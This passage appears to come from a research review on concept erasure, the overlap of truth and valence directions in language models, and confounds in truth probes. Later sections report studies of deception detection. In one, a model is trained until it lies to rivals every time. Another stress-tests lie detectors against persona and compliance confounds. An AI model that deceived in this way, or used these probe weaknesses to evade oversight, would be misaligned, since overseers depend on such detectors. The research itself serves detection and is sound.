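Nonlinear erasure is meant to remove the information about a concept that LEACE leaves behind. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) presents a method that trains two networks together. An encoder turns each activation into a new representation, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from that representation and the value of the erased concept. A penalty pushes the representation towards statistical independence from the concept. Since the decoder receives the concept separately, the encoder can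 drop it and keep everything else.

One test used tweets labelled for sentiment and for the author's race, which the dataset infers from dialect. The method erased race from BERT's representations and preserved sentiment, so this was not a test of erasing sentiment. When little information about race remained, sentiment was easier to predict than with the previous best method, even though only the older method had used sentiment labels. The paper gives figures for the biographies, where the new method lowered gender prediction accuracy to about 56 per cent, roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74 per cent. Two versions of the older method kept profession accuracy at 56 and 61 per cent.

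Their proofs assume that the erased concept is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. If it isn't, they note, no method can both erase the concept perfectly and preserve the rest perfectly. Their simulations suggest that small violations of this assumption do only a little harm. The 80/20 example violates it strongly, so a nonlinear method would also have to lose some information about truth there. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

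### Why a later layer may rebuild sentiment

Each layer of a language model computes nonlinear functions of its input, so it can make a trace detectable by linear probes when it wasn't before. In the lopsided example, suppose the next layer computes whether the remaining number is positive. It is positive for 62 per cent of pleasant statements and 38 per cent of unpleasant ones. The averages for the two groups differ again, so a linear probe at that layer can detect valence.

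If researchers erase sentiment only at the last token, attention in later layers can also copy it back from earlier tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that models also store a summary of sentiment at neutral tokens such as punctuation and names. When they ablated the sentiment direction, commas alone accounted for nearly half of the accuracy lost on film reviews.

Later parts of a model can also compensate for a deletion. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied this by deleting single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some later neurons normally cancel part of a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is deleted, so the final output changes less than that contribution would suggest. These experiments deleted components, not concept directions, so it is only an inference that models also compensate when sentiment is erased.

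*LEACE* addresses these problems with *concept scrubbing*, which fits and applies an eraser at each layer in turn, from first to last. It fits each new eraser to activations that the earlier erasures have already changed, because an eraser fitted to the untouched model could miss a concept that the altered model represents differently.

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left the loss at 0.69, which is good evidence that the model relies on this information. But an older eraser, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. Anyone using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. An estimate of how much its moral judgements depend on sentiment could be too high for the same reason.

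Training new probes on a scrubbed model can show whether the scrubbing worked. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntactic information from translation and parsing models, then trained new linear probes at the encoder's last layer. In almost every condition, there was no test sentence in which the probes labeled every word correctly. Word-by-word translation, which needs no syntax, got only slightly worse.

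Erasing a concept over a few layers often has little effect. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, erased truth from Llama-2-70b-chat five layers at a time, at the last 15 tokens, and measured its accuracy on true-or-false questions. For most groups of layers, the erasure made no noticeable difference. It had the largest effect at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. The other layers may not be needed for these answers, or the model may recover truth in later layers from earlier tokens, where it wasn't erased. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

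### Experiments that remove sentiment

No published experiment appears to have erased sentiment from a language model and then measured how well truth or morality could still be read from it. Several experiments have removed sentiment or valence and measured the effect on sentiment itself.

Radwan (2026) reports the largest effects in *Nine Emotion Centroids*. He averaged activations over about 50 short passages for each of nine emotional categories, including a neutral one, and found the direction along which the nine averages varied most. He then ablated that direction at every layer and token. On sentences from film reviews, sentiment accuracy fell from 88.0 to 82.5 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 84.4 to 68.6 in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 87.6 to 50.5, about chance, in Qwen3-8B. Ablating random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

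These figures probably overstate how much information about sentiment was lost. Radwan measured accuracy with a probe trained on the unaltered activations, and ablation can push all activations to one side of such a probe's threshold even if sentiment remains readable elsewhere. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* retrained the probe after removing a valence direction, and the probe's score hardly changed.

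Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used a stricter control and found much smaller effects. They computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy, gratitude and fear, in two small Qwen2.5 models and removed the subspace spanned by these directions at one layer. They then asked the model whether a text was positive or negative. Removing a subspace in which activations vary a lot changes them more than removing a random subspace of the same rank, so they scaled down the emotion removal until both changed the activations equally. On tweets, removing emotion lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more in the two models than removing a random subspace. On film reviews the difference was about 0.6 points in both models, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scaling makes the comparison fair,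 but it may have left much of the emotional content in place, so this is a test of partial removal at one layer.

A direction can steer a model without being necessary for its normal behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, found that steering along a valence direction changed a model's actions, but removing that direction left the effect of natural cues on those actions almost intact. If truth or moral judgements survived a similar removal, they might still depend on valence, because the model may also represent valence in other directions.

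Some studies of truth have removed something close to sentiment. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth without labels. It attaches both possible answers to each question and finds a direction that gives them probabilities adding up to one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that, before the search, the method groups the model's activations by answer word and subtracts each group's average. By the theorem behind LEACE, this stops any linear probe from detecting which answer word was attached. In sentiment tasks the words can be "Positive" and "Negative", so the step removes a difference in tone between the answers. However, it doesn't remove the tone of the text being judged, which is the more likely confound.

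Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, separated a model's judgement from the way it has to express it. They gave models the same input under different instructions, for example to answer "Yes" or "No", or "A" or "B". The resulting differences in activations lay mostly in a small subspace, typically of eight dimensions, and they removed this subspace from their probes' weights. For a single layer, this gives the same scores as removing it from the activations. The benefit was clearest on negated questions, such as "Is the proposed answer incorrect?":

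| Judgement | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| The conclusion follows | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| The response is safe | 0.480 | 0.891 |

Removing a random subspace of the same rank did not help. The models evidently represent these judgements separately from the answer format. This does not show that they represent them separately from valence, since safe responses also tend to be more pleasant to read than unsafe ones.

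Experiments on morality have removed moral directions rather than sentiment. Cho and colleagues ablated a general morality direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) ablated directions for six moral themes, but without a random-direction control.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would use two sets of sentences, one in which truth and valence vary independently and one in which morality and valence do. Researchers would fit LEACE to the valence labels in half of each set and scrub valence from every token, layer by layer. They would then train new linear and nonlinear valence probes at several layers on the other half, which would cover new topics, to confirm that valence was gone and had not reappeared.

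After erasing sentiment, researchers would measure truth and morality in two ways. Newly trained probes would show what information remains, and the model's true-or-false answers and moral ratings would show whether it can still use that information. Researchers would need to compare each result with the effect of removing a random subspace that changes the activations by the same amount. Fitting a second eraser to deliberately unbalanced labels would show how much damage the labels alone cause.

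If a truth probe trained after balanced erasure performed at chance, the model would have no linear representation of truth apart from valence. If the probe still worked but the model's answers got much worse than under the random control, the two concepts would be causally entangled. If the probe still worked and the answers held up, truth would have a usable direction of its own, though that direction could still overlap geometrically with valence.

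The moral half would be harder to carry out, because kind acts usually sound pleasant and cruel ones unpleasant, whereas grim truths and cheerful falsehoods are easy to write. The balanced set would need many sentences about painful kindness and enjoyable wrongdoing. People would have to rate the tone of each sentence and the morality of the act to confirm that the two vary independently.

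## Why would human text tie truth to goodness?

Kind acts usually sound pleasant, so a model could easily learn to represent morality and valence together. A link between truth and goodness is harder to explain, but it may exist because English uses many of the same words for both.

### One vocabulary for facts, conduct and quality

| Word | Applied to a fact or argument | Applied to conduct | Applied to quality or fit |
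|---|---|---|---|
| good | "a good guess" | "a good deed" | "a good knife" |
| right | "the right answer" | "the right thing to do" | "the right size" |
| sound | "a sound inference" | "sound morals" | "a sound roof" |
| wrong | "the wrong total" | "It was wrong to hit him" | "the wrong shoes" |

"Wrong" is a good prediction for the next word both after "You added where you should have multiplied, which was" and after "You read her diary, which was". At the model's last step, the log odds of "right" against "wrong" are h·d, where h is the vector for the context and d is the vector for "right" minus the vector for "wrong". If t is the model's direction for factual correctness and m is its direction for moral goodness, then t·d and m·d must both be positive for each direction to raise the odds of "right".

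The double meaning of "right" doesn't force t and m to overlap, so a model can still represent the two concepts separately. For example, with t = (1, 0), m = (0, 1) and d = (1, 1), d · t and d · m are both positive although t and m are perpendicular.

Sharing a feature becomes more useful when many words and situations follow the same pattern. Praise often follows both correct answers and good deeds, and apologies often follow both mistakes and cruel remarks. A model with one feature for approval can use what it learns from one kind of text to predict the other. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, trace this idea to a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations generalise automatically.

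But a model must also predict words that fit only moral judgments or only judgments of truth, such as "cruel", which people rarely use for an arithmetic error. The explanation therefore predicts that the truth direction t and the morality direction m overlap partially. If t = (1, 1, 0) and m = (1, 0, 1), they share the first coordinate, which represents approval, and their cosine is 0.5. The single axis that Lu and colleagues report for assent and valence would be an extreme case of overlap.

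### How people rate words

Psychologists knew long before language models existed that people's ratings of words on such qualities are correlated. In 1952, Osgood and Suci introduced the *semantic differential*, a questionnaire in which people rate a word such as "tree" on seven-point scales between opposites such as good–bad and large–small. Researchers then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that explain the correlations between scales. The largest dimension was usually *evaluation* (good–bad). The others that kept appearing were potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive), and Osgood later found the same three dimensions in 30 cultures.

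*A Factor Analytic Study of Semantic Structures* (Wozniak, 1963) summarises the early results. In Osgood's first two studies, evaluation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation the scales shared, and almost half of the total variation. In a third study, 100 students used 76 pairs of adjectives chosen from a thesaurus. It produced eight factors, but evaluation, potency and activity again accounted for most of the variation.

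Honesty and goodness are closely related in these ratings. Darnell (1964), in *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity*, had students rate 20 concepts and analysed 50 of the scales. Good–bad and fair–unfair each had a loading of 0.81 on the evaluative factor, and honest–dishonest had a loading of 0.71. A loading here is the correlation between a scale and a factor. Its square is the share of the scale's variance that the factor explains, which is 66 per cent for good–bad and 50 per cent for honest–dishonest. Together, the four factors in the analysis imply a correlation of about 0.51 between good–bad and honest–dishonest.

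Evaluation explained only 25 per cent of the total variance in this analysis, much less than in Osgood's. Honesty is also a property of people more than of claims, and Darnell didn't use a true–false scale.

In another experiment, Darnell asked students to mark where the best and worst imaginable examples of 20 concepts would fall on 75 scales. On 72 of the scales, the students agreed on which end was better for at least four concepts. Those 72 included 44 of the 46 scales that earlier analyses had classified as non-evaluative. The honest–dishonest scale separated the best from the worst examples for 16 concepts, one more than the good–bad scale.

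However, the scales that mattered depended on the concept. Wozniak describes a study of Navy sonar operators, whose favourable words for sonar signals included "wide", "deep" and "rumbling". What counts as good depends on what people are judging, and being true is one of the main ways a claim can be good. Writing about claims could therefore link truth to goodness even if writing about other things, such as knives or roofs, does not.

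### A surplus of positive words

In 1969, Boucher and Osgood proposed the *Pollyanna hypothesis*, which holds that human communication is universally biased towards the positive. Their evidence came from small cross-cultural studies, which suggested that positive words are more common, more varied in use and easier to learn than negative ones.

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They took the most common words, about 100,000 in total, from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, news, social media and song lyrics. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. Each word received 50 ratings. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5.

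Average ratings typically fell by only about 0.1 points over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking, so the more frequent words were barely more positive than the rarer ones. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had already found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 common English words. Positive words outnumber negative ones among both the more common and the rarer words in these lists, so they are more frequent as a group.

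In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) used ratings of over 20,000 English words and phrases to argue that writers and speakers favour safe words over dangerous ones, and that this preference appears as positivity bias on a good–bad scale. They also reject the standard three dimensions as the basic axes of meaning, partly because valence and dominance (emotion research's counterpart to potency) correlate at 0.72 and 0.49 in two large word lists when they should be independent. A valence direction learned from text might therefore partly represent safety.

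On either interpretation, a surplus of positive words doesn't link truth to valence. Suppose 70 per cent of the evaluative words near "true" and 70 per cent of those near "false" are positive. If a positive word counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, the average is 0.4 in both contexts and the difference is zero. A direction that contrasts the two contexts therefore gets no valence from the surplus, however large it is.

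Suppose positive words score 1 and negative words score −1. If 80 per cent of the words near "true" and 50 per cent of those near "false" were positive, and the rest negative, the averages would be 0.6 and 0, and the contrast between "true" and "false" would include valence. This requires positive words to co-occur with "true" more than with "false". The positivity studies don't measure this, because people rated each word in isolation.

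Positivity could still indirectly affect how a model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark found that truth can correlate with the probability a model assigns to a text, so if pleasant sentences were generally more likely, a model might associate them with truth. This is doubtful for single words, because their frequency barely varies with positivity, but whole sentences could behave differently.

### The same structure in language models

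Kozlowski and his coauthors tested whether language models reproduce the pattern in human ratings. Both their studies use a recent survey of 1,750 people in the United States that repeated a semantic differential from the 1950s. The survey covered 360 words, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

The 2025 study examined token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words before its layers process them. Kozlowski and colleagues built an axis for each of 28 scales, using ten pairs of antonyms per scale. They subtracted the negative word's vector from the positive word's vector in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged the ten differences. A word's position on the axis is the cosine between its vector and this average.

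Principal component analysis of the positions of 301 words on 28 scales in Gemma-3 models found a structure much like the human one. The first three components explained 40 to 55 per cent of the variance, compared with about 11 per cent if the scales were unrelated. In all three model sizes, good–bad was the scale most strongly associated with the first component. Evaluation was also the first component in the survey, with "fraud" and "thief" at one extreme and "graceful" and "peace" at the other.

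In Gemma-3-12B, the cosine between two axes also tended to be higher when people's ratings on the corresponding scales were more strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.76 across pairs of scales. Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then looked for this structure in the middle layers, where researchers usually probe and steer. They gave Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B four prompts about each of the 360 words, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts. They processed the antonyms in the same way to build 32 axes:

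axis = (1/10) Σⱼ (positive wordⱼ − negative wordⱼ)

The words' positions correlated with human ratings at more than 0.3 on every axis and more than 0.8 on the axes that matched best. The first three components explained over 70 per cent of the variance in these positions. That figure depends partly on which words the survey included, so the researchers also analysed the axes themselves. Three components then explained over 45 per cent of the variance in the 3B model and over 33 per cent in the 70B model, compared with about 9 per cent for perpendicular axes. The first component again corresponded closely to evaluation, but the second and third matched the human components less well.

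### Spillover from steering

Shifting "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model associate it more with kindness, an effect called *spillover*. In the smallest Gemma model of the 2025 study, spillover averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes.

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether the model associated a word more with one antonym or the other, such as "soft" or "hard". At a single middle layer, they added a vector along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the word's activations, scaled to 33 per cent of the activation's length. They did not add it at the token where the model chose its answer, so it could affect the answer only through the model's later processing. They repeated this for every word and every pair of axes, in both directions.

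The cosine between two axes strongly predicted the size and direction of the spillover. This is evidence that the concepts are causally entangled when the model applies them to words. General damage from a strong push is an unlikely explanation, because the direction of its effects wouldn't follow the sign of the cosine. In other steering experiments, however, cosine has predicted side effects poorly.

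Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but steering along an axis also had only about a tenth of the effect on that axis's own scale. The smaller spillover is therefore weak evidence that larger models represent concepts more separately.

### What the studies say about true and untrue

True–untrue was one of the 32 scales in the 2026 study, so its axis correlated with human ratings at above 0.3. But the conclusions about cosine and spillover concern the whole set of axes, not true–untrue and good–bad specifically. When Kozlowski and Boutyline discuss AI safety, they mention only as a possibility that true–false and good–bad share a small subspace.

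A high cosine between those two axes would also be hard to interpret. The survey asked about words such as "army" and "city", which can't be true or false. The researchers left out the scale trustworthy–untrustworthy because it was too similar to true–untrue, which suggests people took "true" to mean something like "reliable". An axis that matches their ratings may not be the one a model uses to classify a statement such as "Oslo is in Norway" as true or false.

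The antonyms are also a problem, because they act as unbalanced training data. Words related to truth, such as "genuine" and "honest", are mostly pleasant, and their opposites, such as "fake" and "deceitful", are mostly unpleasant, so the axis probably includes some valence. Pairs such as true–untrue and equal–unequal may also share a component for the negative prefix. The same confounds affect the spillover experiment.

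### Rival explanations

*Superposition* is the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap slightly. A standard bound guarantees that n dimensions can hold about e^(nε²/4) directions whose pairwise cosines all lie between −ε and ε. With 8,192 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is nearly 800 million directions. If activations effectively use only about 100 dimensions, as in Ying and colleagues' data, there is far less room and larger accidental overlaps become more likely.

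Accidental overlaps should not resemble human associations, though. Kozlowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between cosines and survey correlations, which is strong evidence that chance isn't the main cause of the overall pattern. Chance could still explain a small cosine between any two particular axes, including truth and valence.

Preference training is another possible cause. After learning to predict text, most chat models are trained further to give answers that people or other models prefer. If the preferred answers are both accurate and kind, a model might develop a single direction for a good answer. If this were the cause, we would expect little overlap between the directions in a *base model*, which hasn't had this training.

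Neither of the two studies compares models before and after preference training. But in older word vectors such as word2vec, which learned only from text, the angles between axes such as good–bad and rich–poor already reflected cultural associations. Evaluative concepts can therefore overlap without preference training, and there is evidence that moral and other kinds of goodness are entangled in base models too. Preference training could still strengthen the link between truth and goodness.

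People tend to judge a claim truer when it is framed negatively, for example when it says that a fifth of marriages fail within ten years rather than that four-fifths last longer. Expressions such as "sad but true" and "too good to be true" fit this tendency. Training text might therefore link the word "true" to pleasant words but link the truth of whole statements to unpleasant content. In the same model, a truth direction built from antonyms could then have a positive cosine with valence while one built from statements has a negative cosine.

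### Evidence from corpora and training

There is some evidence that changes in text change the angles between concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite earlier work on word vectors trained on successive periods of American print media from 1930 to 2009, in which the angles between axes tracked changes in how writers associated gender with intelligence. This supports the general mechanism but doesn't concern truth.

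To test this directly, researchers would first count how often positive and negative words appear near "true" and "false" in a model's training text, separating uses like "a true statement" from uses like "a true friend". They would also need to rate a sample of factual statements for both accuracy and tone, because the words around "true" may not reflect the tone of true statements. The positivity studies include neither measurement.

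The Kozlowski studies examine finished models, so they can't show when the overlap between truth and valence arises. *Checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, could help show this. If text is the cause, the overlap should appear while the model is still learning to predict text. If preference training is the cause, the overlap should appear or grow sharply during that later stage. If the overlap is due to chance, it should vary between models trained on the same text from different random starting points.

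Changing the training text would be a stronger test of the vocabulary explanation. Researchers could train one small model on ordinary text and another on the same text with "right" and "wrong" replaced by one pair of invented words when they describe facts and a different pair when they describe conduct. "Good" and "bad" would be split the same way. If truth and moral goodness overlapped less in the second model, the shared vocabulary would be a cause. If the overlap stayed the same, other features of the text would have to explain it, such as writers using the same approving tone for correct answers and good deeds.

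## What do truth probes pick up besides truth?

A truth probe learns from labeled examples, so it can pick up any feature that correlates with the labels in its training set. Tone is one candidate, if ordinary writing links truth to goodness. Other candidates are the word "not", how plausible the wording is, the answer the context calls for, and how harmful the content is.

The arithmetic is the same for all of them. Write t for the truth of a statement (1 or −1) and r for the rival property (also 1 or −1), and suppose that a probe's score is

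score = a·t + b·r.

If r equals t throughout the training set, the score is (a + b)t, and we can't tell from the labels how much of it comes from each property. When the two conflict, r = −t and the score is (a − b)t. The probe still works if a is larger than b, performs at chance if they are equal, and ranks falsehoods above truths if b is larger. An AUROC near 0 on conflicting examples therefore suggests that the rival property outweighs truth in the score, not that the model no longer represents truth.

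### Negation

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained on statements without negation failed on negated ones. Such training can't teach a probe the difference between a statement that is true and one that would be true without the word "not". For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but it would be true without the "not".

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with two directions. A general truth direction, g, points from false to true whatever the wording. A polarity-sensitive direction, p, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. The difference of means is then g + p for plain statements and g − p for negated ones. If g and p are perpendicular, the product of the two differences is

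(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|².

A direction learned from plain statements therefore gets negated ones backwards whenever p is longer than g.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested this in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with four versions of each fact (plain true, plain false, negated true and negated false). The direction from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954. The truth directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, so if they are equally long, p is about 1.6 times as long as g.

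In such a model, a search for the strongest pattern finds the polarity-sensitive direction instead of the general one. Vicidomini took the differences between the true and false versions of plain and negated facts and extracted their leading direction, without using labels for which facts were negated. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and 0.157 with the general one.

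### Layer, difficulty and instructions

The effect of negation on truth probes depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Boston is in the United States." The probes classified new statements of this kind almost perfectly from layer 8 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated versions. They classified both kinds well only in the middle layers.

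The two directions account for this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 9 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a temporary stage in the model's processing. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the axes for plain and negated statements align only in later layers. The conclusion of Poulis and colleagues may not hold for every model, since Vicidomini's probe was still inverted at layer 14 of 28, the layer that worked best for plain statements.

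Some probe failures don't involve a rival signal. Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements that were still only about the locations of cities. Probes were almost perfect on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," but performance dropped sharply with three or more cities. On five-city lists, even a probe trained on such lists had an AUROC of only about 0.75, and one trained on two-city lists scored about 0.6. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and may not have worked out the answer by the end of the sentence, which would leave little for a probe to detect.

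Missing knowledge also lowers a probe's score. Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, but 0.792 on a dataset of more obscure facts. The model could complete only 32 per cent of a sample of those obscure facts correctly. Before attributing a low score to a confound, one should check that the model knows the answers.

If the last token of a statement is the answer itself, a probe reading that token can partly learn which words were right in the training set. Vicidomini put a full stop after every statement so that the last token was the same in the true and false versions. Without the full stop, the average AUROC at the embedding layer, before the model had computed anything, was 0.534 instead of 0.5.

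Instructions also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the resulting probes had low cosine similarity with those trained on bare statements, although probes trained with differently worded instructions were similar to one another. With the question, probes trained on arithmetic also classified simple statements about cities almost perfectly. The question may improve results by making the model represent truth more uniformly, but it also makes the model prepare a "yes" or "no" answer, which a probe could pick up.

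### Whatever stands out most

Contrast-consistent search was meant to avoid the problem of misleading labels by using none. If its probe gives the two versions of a question, one with each answer attached, the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both. The idea was that few features other than knowledge would satisfy these conditions.

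Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. For example, if p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for the rest, both terms are zero for every question. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training will find it, so the team also ran experiments.

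Researchers tested unsupervised methods on film reviews using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, the methods correctly classified reviews as positive or negative. The researchers then added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Principal component analysis and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the probes from contrast-consistent search. Whether one of these probes did so depended only on its random starting weights.

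A more realistic distraction was the opinion of another speaker, Alice, whom the prompts introduced as an expert everyone copies. The prompts stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion, and the review had little effect on their predictions. A third experiment involved classifying texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search still learned her opinion on the texts where it applied.

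In the film tests, the tone of the review was the correct answer, so these experiments don't show that truth probes find sentiment, although they are sometimes taken as evidence of it. They show that an opinion or an irrelevant word can displace the correct answer. This is strong evidence against trusting an unsupervised direction without checking it on examples where its possible meanings conflict. The experiments provide little evidence about probes trained on labelled facts, which Farquhar and colleagues used only as an upper limit on performance.

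### The answer that the context calls for

A statement's truth can depend on the sentences before it. "The children are wet" is more likely to be true after "Four children are playing in some water", so a good truth probe should respond to context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of a relevant premise with that of an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters.

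A logistic-regression probe trained on Llama2-7b's activations for school science answers without premises was 93 per cent accurate when relevant premises came first. But random characters moved its output 1.04 times as much as a relevant premise did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained with premises, the ratios were 0.52 and 0.58, so including premises in training reduced the relative effect of irrelevant text but did not remove it.

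The directions still had some causal role. When Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama2-13b's representation of a premise towards "false", the probe's probability for a conclusion supported by that premise fell by up to about ten percentage points.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far context rotates truth vectors in four models. The vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers, came closer together in the middle layers, and never fully lined up. Context that contradicted what a model had learned rotated the vectors further than context that agreed with what it had learned.

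However, the angles would be the same if every truth label were wrong. For each claim, the team told the model either to support it or to refute it, then subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a claim reverses both its vector with context and its vector without, so the angle between them doesn't change. The angles therefore describe how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a claim.

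Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity in a game. The model receives a secret value, 0 or 1, in its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the two, so it may have learned either one.

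Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals, across three training runs. The truth and the prescribed answer are always opposites with rivals, so the probe's average AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

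The second probe shows that the information had not disappeared, so 0.006 isn't good evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. However, the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the model didn't have to work it out or remember it, and the probe may have picked up a copy.

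Aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The labels fit both truth and the prescribed answer, so something else about the model or the training determines which one the probe learns.

Retraining a probe for each prompt can also make it unreliable. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals. Probes retrained under each instruction on conversations with allies had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 when tested on conversations with rivals. A single probe trained under a separate reference instruction stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, the two scores were 0.080 and 0.986, but both probes were perfect on allies, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the difference. The same risk arises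 when researchers use a truth probe to check whether a model has accepted an implanted belief.

Ying and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes that transferred well between most kinds of truth, including ethical statements, but failed on lies told to please a user.

### Plausibility, personas and obedience

True statements tend to be more plausible as text. Schouten and colleagues mention an early truthfulness probe whose output also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists style, topic and frequency as confounds in natural text, and avoids them by training models on an artificial world where each subject has one correct attribute. Errors in the training examples tend to occur together, as they do with unreliable speakers, so a model that detects whether the first statement is true can better predict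 the second. True and false examples still became linearly separable, so a truth direction doesn't require the usual confounds. But in this artificial world, the truth of a statement and the reliability of its source are almost the same thing, which is another case of aliasing.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, each answering questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted the ordinary assistant's consistent answer, even if the character would believe the response.

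In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on these responses. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three sets of questions in which truth conflicts with a rival property:

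- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the model more likely to give another one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not express it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

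The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. One of the earlier probes appears in two versions, in the first two rows.

| What the probe was trained on | Both answers after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, without a chat format | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
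| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
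| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

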